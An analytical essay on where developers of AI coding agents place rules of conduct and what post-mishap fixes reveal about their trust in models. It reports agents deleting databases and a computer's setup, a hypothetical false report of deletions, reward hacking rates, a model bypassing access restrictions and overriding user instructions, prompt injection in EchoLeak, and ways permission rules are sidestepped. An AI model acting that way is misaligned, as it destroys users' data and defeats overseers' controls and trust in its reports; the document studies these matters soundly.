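# What the fix after an AI agent's mishap shows about where its developer places the rules of conduct

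## Where can a rule for an AI agent be kept?

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to carry out a task. It can run commands, edit files, install programs or change a database, and may take many such steps before a person looks at the result, whereas a chatbot only produces text and leaves any action to the reader. OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI are agents for programming work.

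Agents sometimes do damage, as when an agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database in July 2025. The developer then usually makes a fix to prevent a repeat, and can make it in the model's training, in the model's written instructions, or in the software and computer on which the agent works. These fixes differ in whether they depend on the model behaving well, so the developer's choice may indicate how far it trusts the model.

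*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven agent products, defines an agent as a model plus a harness. The model consists of weights, which are numbers that only training changes. The harness is the software around the model that passes it information and carries out its tool calls. Anthropic says of its own product that "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it."

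A norm is a rule of conduct that the agent is expected to follow. A layer is a place where a developer can keep a norm. The five layers are the model, the system prompt, the permissions, the sandbox and the product mode. Following a single action through an agent is the easiest way to see what they are.

### The path of one tool call

Suppose a programmer at an online shop asks an agent to remove some old test accounts. The shop has two databases, a copy for testing and the production database, which holds real customers' records. The relevant rule is "do not delete production data".

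Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the steps that follow in Codex. The harness first assembles a long text for the model, containing the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions, which the model reads each time), a list of the available tools, a description of what the agent may touch and when it must ask, and finally the programmer's request. The model then either writes a final answer or requests a tool call, such as asking the harness to run a command. This tool request is only text, so neither database has changed yet.

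In Claude Code, the harness then checks the requested call against a list of permission rules, which determine what the agent may do with or without approval. According to Anthropic's documentation, the harness checks the rules that deny an action first, then those that require asking the user, then those that allow it, and applies the first match. A broad denial therefore overrides a narrower permission. Some products can also pass the approval question to an action classifier, a second model that judges the proposed action in the user's place. Codex has an optional reviewer of this kind. If the review breaks down or takes too long, the action does not run, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

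If the call passes, the harness runs it, either directly on the programmer's machine or in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and systems the agent can reach. On a programmer's own computer, Codex by default lets commands write only in the current project and gives them no network access, so a command to delete a production database on another machine would fail. However, Bolin notes that the sandbox covers only the command tool that Codex supplies. Tools that the user connects from outside servers have to enforce their own limits, and a database tool could well be one of these.

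The harness then adds the result to the text and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model writes a message to the user instead of another tool call.

### One norm in five places

The developer can place the norm about production data at any point on this path, or at several points at once.

| Layer and form of the norm | Who can change it | How fast | Can the model act against it? | What has to hold |
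|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model: a trained disposition against such deletions | The company that trains the model | Slowly, through further training and a new release | Yes | The disposition extends to situations that training did not cover |
| System prompt: a sentence that forbids them | The maker of the harness, and in some products the user | From the next request | Yes | The model follows the sentence and recognizes production data |
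| Permissions: a rule that blocks the command, or a missing password | The user, an administrator or the maker of the harness | For a rule, from the next tool call | Not by the blocked route, but perhaps by another | The rule covers every form of the command, and no other password is within reach |
| Sandbox: no connection to the production database | The same people | Quickly for a setting, slowly for a new sandbox | Only through a gap | The isolation works and every relevant tool runs inside it |
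| Product mode: the agent plans and changes nothing | The maker builds it and the user selects it | At once, where the mode exists | Only if the mode rests on instructions alone | The user reads the plan before approving it |

A disposition is a tendency to act that training has put into the model's weights. It is present in every product that uses the model, including products whose makers never thought about databases. Barbaste and colleagues found that none of the eleven system prompts contains instructions to refuse harmful requests. They conclude that the makers leave refusals to the model's training and to any filters that the model's provider runs. This is plausible, though the lack of such instructions doesn't show that the training works.

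It is also hard to limit training to its intended effects. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recalls that an OpenAI update in April 2025 made GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI later suspected that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, had combined to cause this. Training a model to leave production data alone may likewise have unwanted effects, such as making an agent hesitate over ordinary deletions.

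Many makers of harnesses do not have this option, because they run other companies' models, but they can compensate for a model's weaknesses in the system prompt. Hermes, an agent from Nous Research that works with many models, adds firm instructions on tool use for models from OpenAI, Google and several others, but not for Claude. Comments in its code cite failures that its programmers had observed in particular models.

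A developer can change the system prompt quickly. OpenAI, for example, delivers the instructions for Codex from its own servers, so it can alter them without asking users to install anything. But a sentence in a prompt only influences what the model writes next. Barbaste and colleagues call prompt text "a behavioral wish, not a mechanism". They give the example of OpenCode, an open-source agent that tells the model its editing tool will fail if the model has not read the file first, although the code contains no such check. A model that is trying to follow a rule may also break it by mistake, for instance by taking the production database for the test copy.

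Permissions put the rule in program code instead of written instructions. Anthropic says that Claude Code enforces these rules, not the model, and that written instructions affect only what Claude tries to do. But the rules for commands work by comparing text. A rule against commands that begin with "git push", which sends changes to a shared repository, does not catch the same operation written as "git -C . push". Anthropic therefore warns that such a rule is not a security boundary around the program. The University of Vermont's guidance to staff adds that an agent can reach a file through its built-in file tools or through a program it starts from the command line, and that a control on one path does not automatically cover the other. In the shop's case, a rule that blocks the usual deletion command might not stop a short script that does the same thing.

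Withholding a credential does not have this weakness, since the wording of a command makes no difference when the agent has no password. The cloud version of Codex makes secrets available while the environment is being set up and removes them before the agent starts work. The developer has to trust that no copy remains, for instance in a configuration file that the agent can read.

A sandbox also works regardless of how a command is worded. According to lecture slides from UT Austin, an agent's mistaken view of its own actions does not weaken this boundary, because the operating system enforces it without relying on "good intentions". *Running Codex safely* shows a configuration OpenAI uses internally, which requires Codex to stay in the sandbox and restricts the network addresses it can reach. OpenAI uses the sandbox even though it trains the model and can change that layer too.

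Sandboxes take a lot of work to build, and five of the eleven products that Barbaste and colleagues examined have none built in. The developers of one of these, Pi, defend the omission by arguing that a partial sandbox within the program "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". This is a fair objection to a weak sandbox, but it is less persuasive against isolation by the operating system, which Pi's users can add themselves.

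A product mode is a selectable setting that changes what the agent may do and who approves it. The four companies in the study that both train models and sell harnesses (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral) all offer a planning-only mode; in Claude Code it is one of several permission modes. In Gemini CLI's version, the model still sees the full list of tools but can use only the read-only ones, and the user has to approve the plan before the agent leaves the mode. A mode is thus largely a package of the other layers, and it is as strong as the layers it relies on. Once the user approves the plan, whether the agent follows the rule depends on whether the user noticed which database the plan named.

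### Outcome and conduct

A fix can ensure an outcome, in this case that the production data cannot be lost. It can also ensure that the agent behaves properly, which means it checks which database it is connected to, asks when the request is unclear and reports truthfully what it did. Developers want both, but the layers differ in how well they ensure each.

In the shop example, the developer puts the agent into a sandbox with no connection to the production database. The agent issues the same deletion command as before, but the command fails and the customers' records are safe. The agent's conduct has not improved, so if another customer runs the same model without the sandbox, the agent can issue the command again and delete the records. A trained disposition may make the agent more careful wherever it works, but it does not make the deletion impossible anywhere.

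For a single shop with a well-isolated agent, the outcome is almost all that matters. But some tasks require dangerous access. If the shop wants the agent to delete the records of customers who have closed their accounts, the agent needs a connection to the production database and permission to delete from it. The correct command and the disastrous one may differ only in which records they select. Whether a deletion is proper depends on what the user asked for, and a rule that matches the text of commands doesn't take that into account. An action classifier can, but it is also a model and can make mistakes. A human reviewer can do the same, but this takes attention. The shop depends on the agent's conduct for whatever these checks don't cover.

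A sandbox also cannot enforce norms that an agent breaks only through what it says. One version of Claude Code's system prompt, for example, forbids the model to claim that all tests pass when the output shows failures. Isolating the model from files and networks would not prevent such a false report. Hermes enforces part of this norm in code, with a check that can stop the agent from ending its work before it has verified the result. Code can require evidence for claims that its developers anticipated, but it cannot make the agent honest about everything else.

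The two kinds of remedy affect each other a little. When a user of Claude Code refuses an action and adds a comment, the harness passes the comment to the model as the reason for the refusal, and the agent continues. Codex includes a description of its sandbox in the text that the model reads. Such information can improve the agent's conduct for the rest of the session, but it doesn't change the model's weights.

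### Why repairs are evidence

OpenAI and Anthropic publish specifications of how their models should behave. Many companies that sell agents publish nothing as detailed, and some also keep their code closed. Even for Claude Code, Barbaste and colleagues had to work from a copy of the source that began to circulate in March 2026. Customers of a company that publishes neither a detailed specification nor its code may have no way to look up whether an agent is supposed to leave production data alone, or what is supposed to keep it from touching that data. They may learn of the rule only when an agent breaks it and the company announces a fix.

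Product changes can reveal norms in this way even without an accident. Mistral's coding agent had a hard rule against committing changes (recording them in a project's history). Mistral deleted the rule between April and July 2026, with the note "Loosened the no-git-commit constraint", and the prompt now explains how to commit. OpenAI's instructions for GPT-5.2 in Codex prohibited commits, while those for GPT-5.6 do not mention them. OpenCode kept its prohibition. Barbaste and colleagues interpret these changes as a sign of growing trust in the models, which they say now follow the norm without a reminder.

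That reading seems too confident. Mistral's change looks at least as much like a decision that users want the agent to commit, in which case the norm itself has changed. The lack of an instruction in Codex could mean that the norm has moved into the weights or that OpenAI has dropped it. We can't tell which explanation is correct from a harness's source code, since it doesn't include the model's training.

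Incident records do not settle such questions either. Ezell and colleagues note that public databases of AI incidents depend on voluntary reports and usually lack sensitive material, such as the reasoning text the agent produced before it acted. Outsiders who want to know why an agent deleted something therefore often have little evidence besides the company's account and the repair. The repair is useful evidence because it is an action that takes the company some effort, and customers can sometimes check it. But the company may repair a different part of the system from the one at fault. In an example from Ezell and colleagues, an agent sends private data to a stranger because a web page contained hidden instructions. The developer could improve how the harness filters incoming text, or block the agent from websites known to contain such instructions. Either change might prevent the next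 leak without establishing whether the model should have ignored the instructions by itself.

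## When is a fix evidence of what its developer believes?

Suppose the shop's agent has deleted the production data, and three days later the company that makes the agent announces a new permission rule that requires approval before the agent deletes anything in a production database. A customer can conclude from this that the company distrusts its model only if a company that trusted its model would probably have done something else. If both kinds of company would have added the rule, the announcement isn't evidence of whether this one trusts its model.

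American courts deal with a similar inference. Suppose someone falls on a staircase, the owner then adds a handrail, and the injured person's lawyer presents the handrail as an admission of fault. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which the legal website Justia reproduces in *Rule 407. Subsequent Remedial Measures*, bars the use of later safety measures to prove negligence or a defect in a product. One reason is that people may not make repairs if they fear the repairs will count against them. Another is that a later repair is "not in fact an admission", according to the drafting committee's notes in Justia's *2010 US Code* (2010), because it is equally consistent with a mere accident or the injured person's own carelessness.

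The legal rule does let lawyers use a repair for other purposes, such as proving who controlled what caused the harm or that a precaution was feasible, if the other side disputes the point. Likewise, the new permission rule shows that the company controls the permission layer and could write the rule in three days. The company could probably have added it before the accident. Either it was content to leave the norm to the model and the user, or it had not thought of the danger. The product's state before a mishap can therefore be better evidence of trust than the repair.

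### An example with invented numbers

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, determines how much a fix should change an estimate of what its developer believes. The numbers here are invented.

The customer starts by giving two possibilities a 50% chance each. The first is that "the developer relies on the model", meaning that it expects the model to follow the norm about production data and treats restrictions in code as a temporary support. The second is that the developer intends to keep the norm in code however good the model becomes.

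The customer then sees a permission fix within three days. A developer that relies on the model would make one with probability 0.80, because its customers are angry and training takes longer. A developer that does not rely on the model would do so with probability 0.95. The new probability of non-reliance is

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80) = 0.475 / 0.875 ≈ 54%.

The fix has moved the customer by four percentage points. Now suppose that a year later the developer loosens the rule for a new model and cites the model's better judgment. Given that the rule exists, let the probability of this be 0.40 if the developer relies on the model and 0.05 if it does not. The calculation is easier in odds. The odds of reliance began at 1 to 1, and each observation multiplies them by the ratio of its two probabilities:

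1 × (0.80 / 0.95) × (0.40 / 0.05) ≈ 6.7.

Odds of 6.7 to 1 are a probability of 87%. The loosening has a large effect on the odds because it is eight times as probable under one hypothesis as under the other, even though a developer that relies on the model would leave the rule alone more often than not.

If the year passes without any loosening, the customer learns less. The two probabilities are then 0.60 and 0.95, and the customer's belief in reliance falls to 35%.

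The 87% result depends heavily on the 0.05 figure. Users complain about approval requests, and a developer that doesn't trust the model may give in and mention the better model because it sounds good. If the probability of that is 0.20 instead of 0.05, the ratio drops from 8 to 2 and the customer's estimate falls to 63%.

For a company that runs another firm's model, the first observation is almost no evidence of what the company believes. The company cannot retrain the model whatever its opinion of it, so both probabilities might be about 0.95. If they are 0.94 and 0.95, the probability of non-reliance rises from 50% to 50.3%. The company can still choose between a sentence in the system prompt and a rule in code, and that choice may reveal a little about how far it trusts the model to obey.

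### Other reasons for choosing a fix

Several confounding factors influence the choice of fix and can make it look like a judgment about the model when it is not. They are ownership of the weights, speed, cost, legal exposure, the kind of threat and visibility.

Speed matters most in the first days after a mishap, long before a retrained model could be ready. A company in Replit's position, with a customer's deleted database in the news, will probably change whatever it can that week. The product team may also be able to ship a rule without involving the people who train the model, in which case the fix reflects only that team's view.

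Practical drawbacks can discourage either kind of fix. A permission rule is easy to write but can be disruptive to use, since every approval request interrupts somebody. Training needs computing power and testing, and can have side effects. Ezell and colleagues cite experiments in which edits to a model's weights lowered its scores on several benchmarks, and note that rewarding a model for turning down harmful requests can make it refuse too much. A developer may have great confidence in training and still not want to retrain a model over one deleted database.

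Legal exposure affects what a company says as well as what it does. According to Ezell and colleagues, organizations are unsure what liability they incur by documenting an incident and sharing the details, and this discourages full reports. Rule 407 gives some protection to the repair in American federal courts, but its text covers "measures" and does not mention the explanations that companies publish with them. A cautious lawyer could therefore approve the new permission rule and delete the paragraph explaining why the company thought it necessary. A company that expects to face a regulator may also prefer a fix it can demonstrate, and it is much easier to show that the harness now blocks a command than to show that a model has become more careful.

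The same fix can be evidence of different beliefs, depending on the threat it addresses. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in an email or a web page that the agent may read and carry out. Suppose a model resists 999 such attempts out of 1,000 (another invented figure). An attacker who can make 3,000 independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, so a developer could think very highly of this model and still build a sandbox around it. When an agent is working for an honest user, nobody is searching for the one request in a thousand that goes wrong. A restriction against attackers is therefore poor evidence that the developer distrusts the model in ordinary work.

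Public counts of fixes are skewed toward changes that users notice. Release notes tend to mention a permission change because users will run into it, while a training change may go unmentioned among hundreds of others in a new model. Suppose a developer makes five fixes in permissions and five in training, and announces all the permission fixes but only one of the training fixes. Outsiders will find that five out of six fixes were outside the model, when the true share is half. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep a change log for every model version, covering training data, feedback, training methods and the harness, and show it to investigators on request. This would remove much of the distortion for investigators, though not for the public, but keeping and sharing such logs is largely voluntary at present.

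### How the stated cause steers the remedy

A company usually explains a mishap before or while it announces the fix, and the explanation narrows the choice of fix. Ezell and colleagues offer a framework that makes this easier to see. They adapt it from the "human factors" methods of aviation and other dangerous industries, which trace an accident back along a chain of causes, from the practices of an organization to the last person's error. For AI agents they distinguish three kinds of cause:

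- System factors are what the developer built: the training data and feedback, the training method, the system prompt and the scaffolding (their word for the harness).
- Contextual factors are the circumstances of the particular job: how the user defined the task, which tools the agent had and what information reached it.
- Cognitive errors are failures in what the agent did with all this. It may overlook an input, misunderstand it, choose badly or carry out a good choice wrongly. The authors use these terms for observable behaviour and do not claim that an agent thinks as a person does.

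Cognitive errors are closest to the harm, but they arise from the other two.

One of their examples is an accident that the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris described in 2024. He had written a small program that let Claude run commands and see the results. He asked Claude to connect to a desktop computer on his network without knowing the computer's address, then walked away and forgot about it. The agent went on to make system changes that left the computer unusable. The framework could sort the possible causes as follows, though none of them has been established in this case.

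| Possible cause | Kind of factor | Fix it suggests | Who can make it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training rewarded the model for doing more than the user asked | System | Retrain the model | Anthropic |
| The program ran each command without asking | System | Add an approval step | Shlegeris |
| The request did not say where to stop | Contextual | Write a narrower request | Shlegeris |
| The agent had more access than the task needed | Contextual | Reduce its permissions | Shlegeris |
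| The agent misjudged what its user wanted | Cognitive | None directly; the cause of the misjudgment comes first | Depends on that cause |

All five descriptions could be true at once. Choosing one largely determines the fix, and usually who has to make it. Three of the five would leave the model unchanged and require Shlegeris to make the fix.

The choice of fix can also influence how a developer describes the cause. Ezell and colleagues admit that the line between system and context is blurred. If a training signal rewards the wrong thing, for instance, a developer can redesign the signal or communicate the goal of the task more clearly. They advise analysts to use whichever category helps most in finding a correction. This is reasonable advice for an engineer, but it makes it harder for an outsider to infer what a company believes, because a company that has already decided to change the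 permissions has good reason to describe the cause as excessive access.

Sometimes the stated cause of a mishap nearly determines the fix. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI attributed this to a change in the system prompt that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. If that account is correct, any developer would correct the prompt, whether or not it trusted the model.

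In other cases outsiders can't tell which cause a fix addressed. EchoLeak was a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a user's email. A malicious email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Researchers reported the weakness and Microsoft fixed it. Ezell and colleagues identify a system factor (the harness caught neither the incoming instructions nor the outgoing data) and a contextual one (the attacker's text was in the inbox), but they can only suggest possible cognitive factors. The model may have mistaken the hidden text for a request from the user, or it may have recognized the text as foreign and complied anyway, which would be much more worrying for anyone hoping to rely on it. Investigators would need the activity logs, the model's reasoning text and the patch's change logs to decide between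 these explanations, and even reasoning text does not always reflect how a model reached its output.

### The deleted season of *The Challenge*

A case from Swedish television shows how much can depend on the stated cause of a mishap, even when it is uncertain whether an agent was involved. In October 2026 the broadcaster TV4 postponed a season of the reality show *The Challenge* from 22 November to 2027 because the finished edit had vanished. Sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that the production company, Mastiff, had given an AI agent access to the server and that the agent had erased the edit. In the first reports, summarized on 14 October in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026), TV4 confirmed a technical breakdown and said it did not know of the claim about AI.

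The broadcaster's account then changed twice within a day, according to the Russian outlet The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*. The programme director, Mia Lindqvist, first denied that an AI agent had acted on its own. She added that most production companies now use AI and that the main problem was Mastiff's failed backup. At about 3 p.m., TV4 announced that its investigation had traced the loss to "the human factor" at Mastiff, not to AI. Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reported the same finding on 19 October. Digital Trends' *A TV show's entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* says Lindqvist did not entirely rule out AI, which may reflect her earlier statement.

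The agent's role is thus disputed. TV4's version has a named company behind it, which claims to have investigated. But TV4 has kept the details of the investigation private, as Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* points out, and nobody has reported what the agent was supposed to do on the server. This is too little evidence to count the case as an agent's mishap.

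The two versions still call for different fixes. If an agent erased the edit, Mastiff should remove its permission to delete or keep it off that server. If an employee did, Mastiff should review its procedures and who has access. Mastiff makes television programmes, so retraining a model is not an option in either case. A working backup is the right response to both versions, so an announcement of better backups would be about equally probable under either and would not help anyone decide between them.

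"The human factor" is also a vague phrase. TV4 used it to rule out AI, but another company could use it for an employee who gave an agent full access to a server and left it unsupervised. The person and the agent would then both be causes. In the aviation methods that Ezell and colleagues draw on, investigators treat a person's error as one link in a chain of causes and ask what made it possible. A company that stops investigating at the person's error has a reason to leave its agent unchanged, so the lack of a fix doesn't show that the company is confident in the model.

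### Signs that carry more weight

The lasting fix is better evidence of a developer's beliefs than the first one. Three days after a mishap, nearly every developer does what is quick. After six months, the need for speed no longer explains much, and a developer that owns the weights has had the chance to retrain the model. If it has retrained and removed the emergency rule, it probably relies on the model. If it has retrained and kept the rule, it may want both, or may have found the training insufficient. A series of changes, such as OpenAI made after its incidents of 2026, therefore gives outsiders more evidence than a single announcement. Very old restrictions are less reliable evidence, because a rule can also survive through neglect.

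Whether users can switch the restriction off is also evidence of what the developer believes. When a developer lets any user disable an approval step with one setting, it accepts that in some sessions only the model's own judgment will prevent damage. It probably wouldn't accept this if it expected the model to fail often. A restriction that nobody outside the company can remove suggests that the developer is unwilling to rely on the model or the user to follow the norm. However, a company may also offer the switch for commercial reasons. Experienced programmers dislike interruptions, and the company may want to keep them as customers while its terms of use make them responsible for the result.

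In the invented example, the most informative observation was that the developer relaxed a restriction for a later model, and there is some evidence that developers do think this way. *The Latticework* (2026) quotes a post in which Rajasekaran, who works on Anthropic's harnesses, writes that every component of a harness "encodes an assumption about what the model can't do on its own", and that these assumptions can quickly become outdated as models improve. According to timetobuildbob's *Harness Design Moves, Not Shrinks*, Anthropic acted on this with Claude Opus 4.6 by dropping a component that had divided long work into stages. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* describes a similar shift, in which the model writes code to coordinate its own tool calls and decides what to keep from the results. On BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, letting Opus 4.6 filter its own tool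 outputs raised its accuracy from 45.3% to 61.6%.

These are changes to components that help a model do its work, and they don't show that Anthropic has loosened any safety restriction. A developer can test changes of this kind much more reliably than it can test the loosening of a restriction. If a planning aid has become unnecessary, scores on ordinary tasks will show it within days. But if an agent wrongly deletes something in one session out of 10,000, a test of 1,000 sessions has a 90% chance of showing no wrongful deletion. A developer that removes a limit on deletion must therefore rely more on its general opinion of the model, so removing that limit is stronger evidence of trust than removing a planning aid.

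A developer's stated reason for a fix is worth reading, but it is easy to give whether or not it is true. It is more credible when it is specific enough for outsiders to check, or when it is embarrassing. OpenAI's admission that its own changes may have made GPT-4o flatter users is more believable because it did nothing for the company's reputation for training models. A reason that shifts the blame to a customer or a contractor needs other evidence to support it. A stated reason is also less credible if the company's actions do not fit it, for example if the company blames a careless user and then restricts the agent for everyone.

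Finally, the part of a mishap that a developer leaves unrepaired can also be evidence of what it believes. Suppose the shop's agent deleted the production data and then reported that it had removed only test accounts. The developer blocks such deletions and announces nothing about the false report. It may be relying on the model to be truthful in future, have no remedy for false reports, or have changed the training without mentioning it. An omission is informative only if a repair would have been easy and outsiders would have seen it. For instance, the developer could have made the harness print a list of the deleted records next to the agent's summary. If it had months to add such a list and did not, it is probably willing to rely on the agent's reports, or does not regard the false report as a serious part of what went wrong.

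## What does a developer assume when it edits the system prompt?

Suppose the shop's developer responds to the deletion by adding one sentence to the system prompt: "Never delete records from a production database unless the user has asked for exactly that." The rule is now part of the model's input at each step, but the agent's weights, tools and passwords haven't changed, so it could still delete the data.

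A new sentence in the system prompt can by itself change an agent's behaviour almost at once. Lucas Hansen, a cofounder of the AI education nonprofit CivAI, said in Fortune (2025) that a new system prompt can do this without a full update.

### Obedience and judgement

A developer that makes this edit assumes that the model will follow the rule once it has read it, and that somebody has to state the rule, since the agent deleted the data when nobody had. The edit therefore relies on the model's obedience, which is following a norm it has been given, rather than its judgement, which is working out from the situation what to do when no instruction covers the case. An obedient agent spares the customers' records because the prompt forbids deleting them, whereas an agent with good judgement would have noticed without the rule that the programmer wanted test accounts removed and that this database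 held real customers.

A developer can estimate an agent's judgement and obedience by running the same tasks with and without the rule and counting violations. The violation rate without the rule roughly measures judgement, and the drop after adding the rule roughly measures obedience. A prompt edit makes sense when the violation rate is too high without the rule and acceptable with it.

The distinction is imperfect because most rules take some judgement to apply. To obey the sentence about production data, the agent has to recognize a production database and decide what the user "asked for". A ban on one named command requires much less judgement.

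Some prompt edits also supply facts, and a developer can make these without having a low opinion of the model. Ezell and colleagues describe a change Anthropic made to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's prompt in September 2024. The new text instructed Claude not to describe news from after its training cutoff as unverified or a rumour, but to tell the user its cutoff date. They suggest that Claude's earlier answers may have confused people. A model can't use good judgement to work out what happened after its training data ended. Similarly, the shop's agent may have had no means of finding out the name of the production database unless the prompt included it.

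A model's obedience to its system prompt depends on training. Ezell and colleagues cite work from 2024 on "instruction hierarchies", in which a model should give the system prompt priority over user messages and tool outputs. Without that priority, an agent with the prompt "you are a car salesman bot" may drop the role when a customer asks it to research something unrelated. A company that edits the prompt of another firm's model is relying on that firm to have trained the model to obey it.

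### Grok in May and July 2025

xAI blamed the system prompt for several public failures of Grok in 2025, and after those of May and July it also described its repairs. Grok was a chatbot that replied to posts on the social network X, where anyone could read its answers. It was not acting as a tool-using agent in either case and had no files or databases to damage. The cases are still useful because xAI repaired the same layer that the shop's developer has just edited.

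In May, Grok kept bringing up an alleged white genocide in South Africa. According to xAI's statement, reproduced by VentureBeat, somebody changed the prompt without authorization at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, bypassing the company's review process. xAI announced that it would publish Grok's prompts, add checks to stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers day and night. These measures gave Grok no new rules. Someone presumably restored the old wording, but the lasting change was in who may edit the prompt and who can read it.

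xAI had given the same explanation for an incident in February, according to The Decoder (2025), so it had good reason to control the editing more tightly. But it did not name the person responsible or explain how the change had escaped review.

If xAI's account is correct, Grok caused the harm in May by obeying an instruction that the company itself considered contrary to its values. Anyone who can edit the system prompt of such an obedient model can influence every conversation that uses the prompt. xAI restricted who could edit the prompt and left the model as obedient as before. It could also have tried to train Grok to leave politics out of a conversation about business software, but its statement doesn't mention such training.

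Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that xAI attributed the July failure to a software update, which inserted old, discarded instructions into Grok's input on the night of 7 July. The update was live for 16 hours, and Grok posted antisemitic remarks. xAI took the bot offline, removed the old code, restructured the system and said it would publish the new prompt. The checks it had announced in May were meant to stop employees from editing the prompt without review, but these instructions arrived through an update to other software.

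Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* quotes some of the discarded instructions. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and another directed it to reflect the tone and language of the post it was answering. In a statement quoted by The Post Millennial, xAI said the cause was "independent of the underlying language model".

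That claim seems too strong. None of the quoted instructions told the model to be antisemitic. In May the prompt called for a specific answer, but in July it set a tone and left the content to the model. A model with better judgement could have been blunt and matched the tone of an angry post without adopting its extremist views. PolitiFact attributes Grok's behaviour to its training material as well as its instructions, while xAI's explanation pointed to the instructions, which the company could repair within days.

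Besides the discarded instructions, some lines that xAI had added to Grok's public prompt just before the failure were also suspicious. One was an instruction to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and another was to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided that they were substantiated. In its apology, xAI blamed the discarded instructions and not these lines. Later in July, however, xAI apparently removed the permission to be politically incorrect from the prompt of its next model, Grok 4, according to BusinessGhana's *xAI says it has fixed Grok 4's problematic responses*. It also removed a line about a "fantastic" dry sense of humour and added an instruction to consult sources representing all sides, but it kept the line about media bias.

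So xAI changed the prompt's wording after the July incident, as well as the code that assembles it. The new prompt also required Grok's answers to come from its "independent analysis" and not from the views of Elon Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. This is an instruction to use judgement, so how well the model follows it depends on how good its judgement is. Outsiders can't easily tell how much the new wording helped, because xAI had replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4 on 9 July.

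### Flattery in GPT-4o

The July case raises the question of what a prompt can do about a fault in the model itself. OpenAI faced that question more plainly with its update of 25 April 2025, which made GPT-4o flatter its users. Ezell and colleagues recount that OpenAI later connected the flattery to changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. These were changes in training, so the flattery came from the weights rather than the prompt.

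A developer in this position can add a sentence against flattery to the system prompt within hours. It can also roll the model back to its previous weights, as OpenAI did within days. A rollback requires no new training, but it also undoes any improvements the update made.

A developer that edits the prompt first and rolls back the model second may believe that the prompt is a stopgap and that the real repair belongs in the weights. The order is weak evidence of this, because a developer in a hurry would start with the prompt anyway. The rollback is stronger evidence, because the developer accepts a real loss by making it. A company would have had less reason to withdraw the update if it expected one sentence in the prompt to cure the flattery.

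Flattery is also hard to forbid with a written instruction. Users want a friendly assistant, and whether encouragement counts as flattery depends on how good their work is. A model that has learned to praise bad ideas may try to follow an instruction to "be honest" and still praise them, because its judgment of the ideas is also faulty.

### How much does a written rule change?

Anthropic has measured how a written rule affects reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in a task's scoring to get credit without doing the work. For example, a coding agent might delete a failing test instead of fixing the program. In one experiment, Anthropic gives models coding problems that have no honest solution, so the right response is to report that the task can't be done. It runs the problems once with no extra instruction and once with a prompt that discourages hacking.

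In the system card, the report released with Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic says that the model hacked less often than all its predecessors in both settings. *Reward Hacking*, a page of notes on the card, gives the rates from the card's chart, and longform.social's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* gives the rates for a later model.

| Model | Hacking rate without the prompt | Hacking rate with the prompt |
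|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45% | 12.5% |

Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 cheated equally often without a prompt telling them not to. With the prompt, Opus 4.7 cheated a third as often as Opus 4.6. On this test, the newer model was much more obedient but showed no sign of better judgement. Mythos Preview cheated least without the prompt and Opus 4.7 cheated least with it, so a developer's choice of model might depend on whether the developer can write the prompt.

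These rates are probably imprecise. They are all multiples of 2.5%, which would fit 40 attempts per setting. If so, Opus 4.6 hacked only three fewer times with the prompt, which could easily be chance. The drop for Opus 4.7, from 18 hacks to 5, would be much harder to explain by chance.

A second experiment used tasks on a computer's graphical interface. For example, Anthropic might ask the model to forward an email that does not exist, and the model might write the email itself and forward it without asking. *Reward Hacking* reports that a prompt discouraging such behavior reduced its rate from 13.3% to 3.8% for Mythos Preview. For Opus 4.6, the rate rose from 24% to 31.6%. Whether the instruction backfired or the increase is noise, the prompt did not provide the intended protection for Opus 4.6.

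Anthropic also found that Mythos Preview did not always follow instructions. During training, the model sometimes got around access restrictions, for example by reaching a command line from an interface meant to prevent this. Anthropic says that prompts asking models to avoid such actions "were not always effective". In a few training runs, a model justified bypassing an explicit constraint by reading its wording narrowly. In separate coding tests, a cautionary prompt made Mythos Preview almost always avoid irreversible operations, but the model occasionally replaced an explicit instruction with its own plan. For example, when a user asked it to run a particular text-editing command, it declined and rewrote several files instead.

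Prompts can work well when the model already behaves acceptably most of the time. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 compares the model with no system prompt to the model with the system prompt of claude.ai, Anthropic's chat product. The prompt raised the share of harmless replies to single harmful requests from 96.34% to 98.54%, which means harmful replies fell by more than half. It also made the model a little too cautious, raising refusals of acceptable requests from 0.09% to 0.47%.

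The difference was greater in long simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm. Opus 5 behaved appropriately throughout 69% of them without a prompt and 90% with the claude.ai prompt, each with a margin of error of nine points. Anthropic's reviewers had found that the model wrote overlong replies, speculated about diagnoses and sometimes suggested substitutes for self-harm that experts dispute. Before the release, Anthropic added instructions against these habits to the claude.ai prompt, and it reports that the habits became meaningfully less common.

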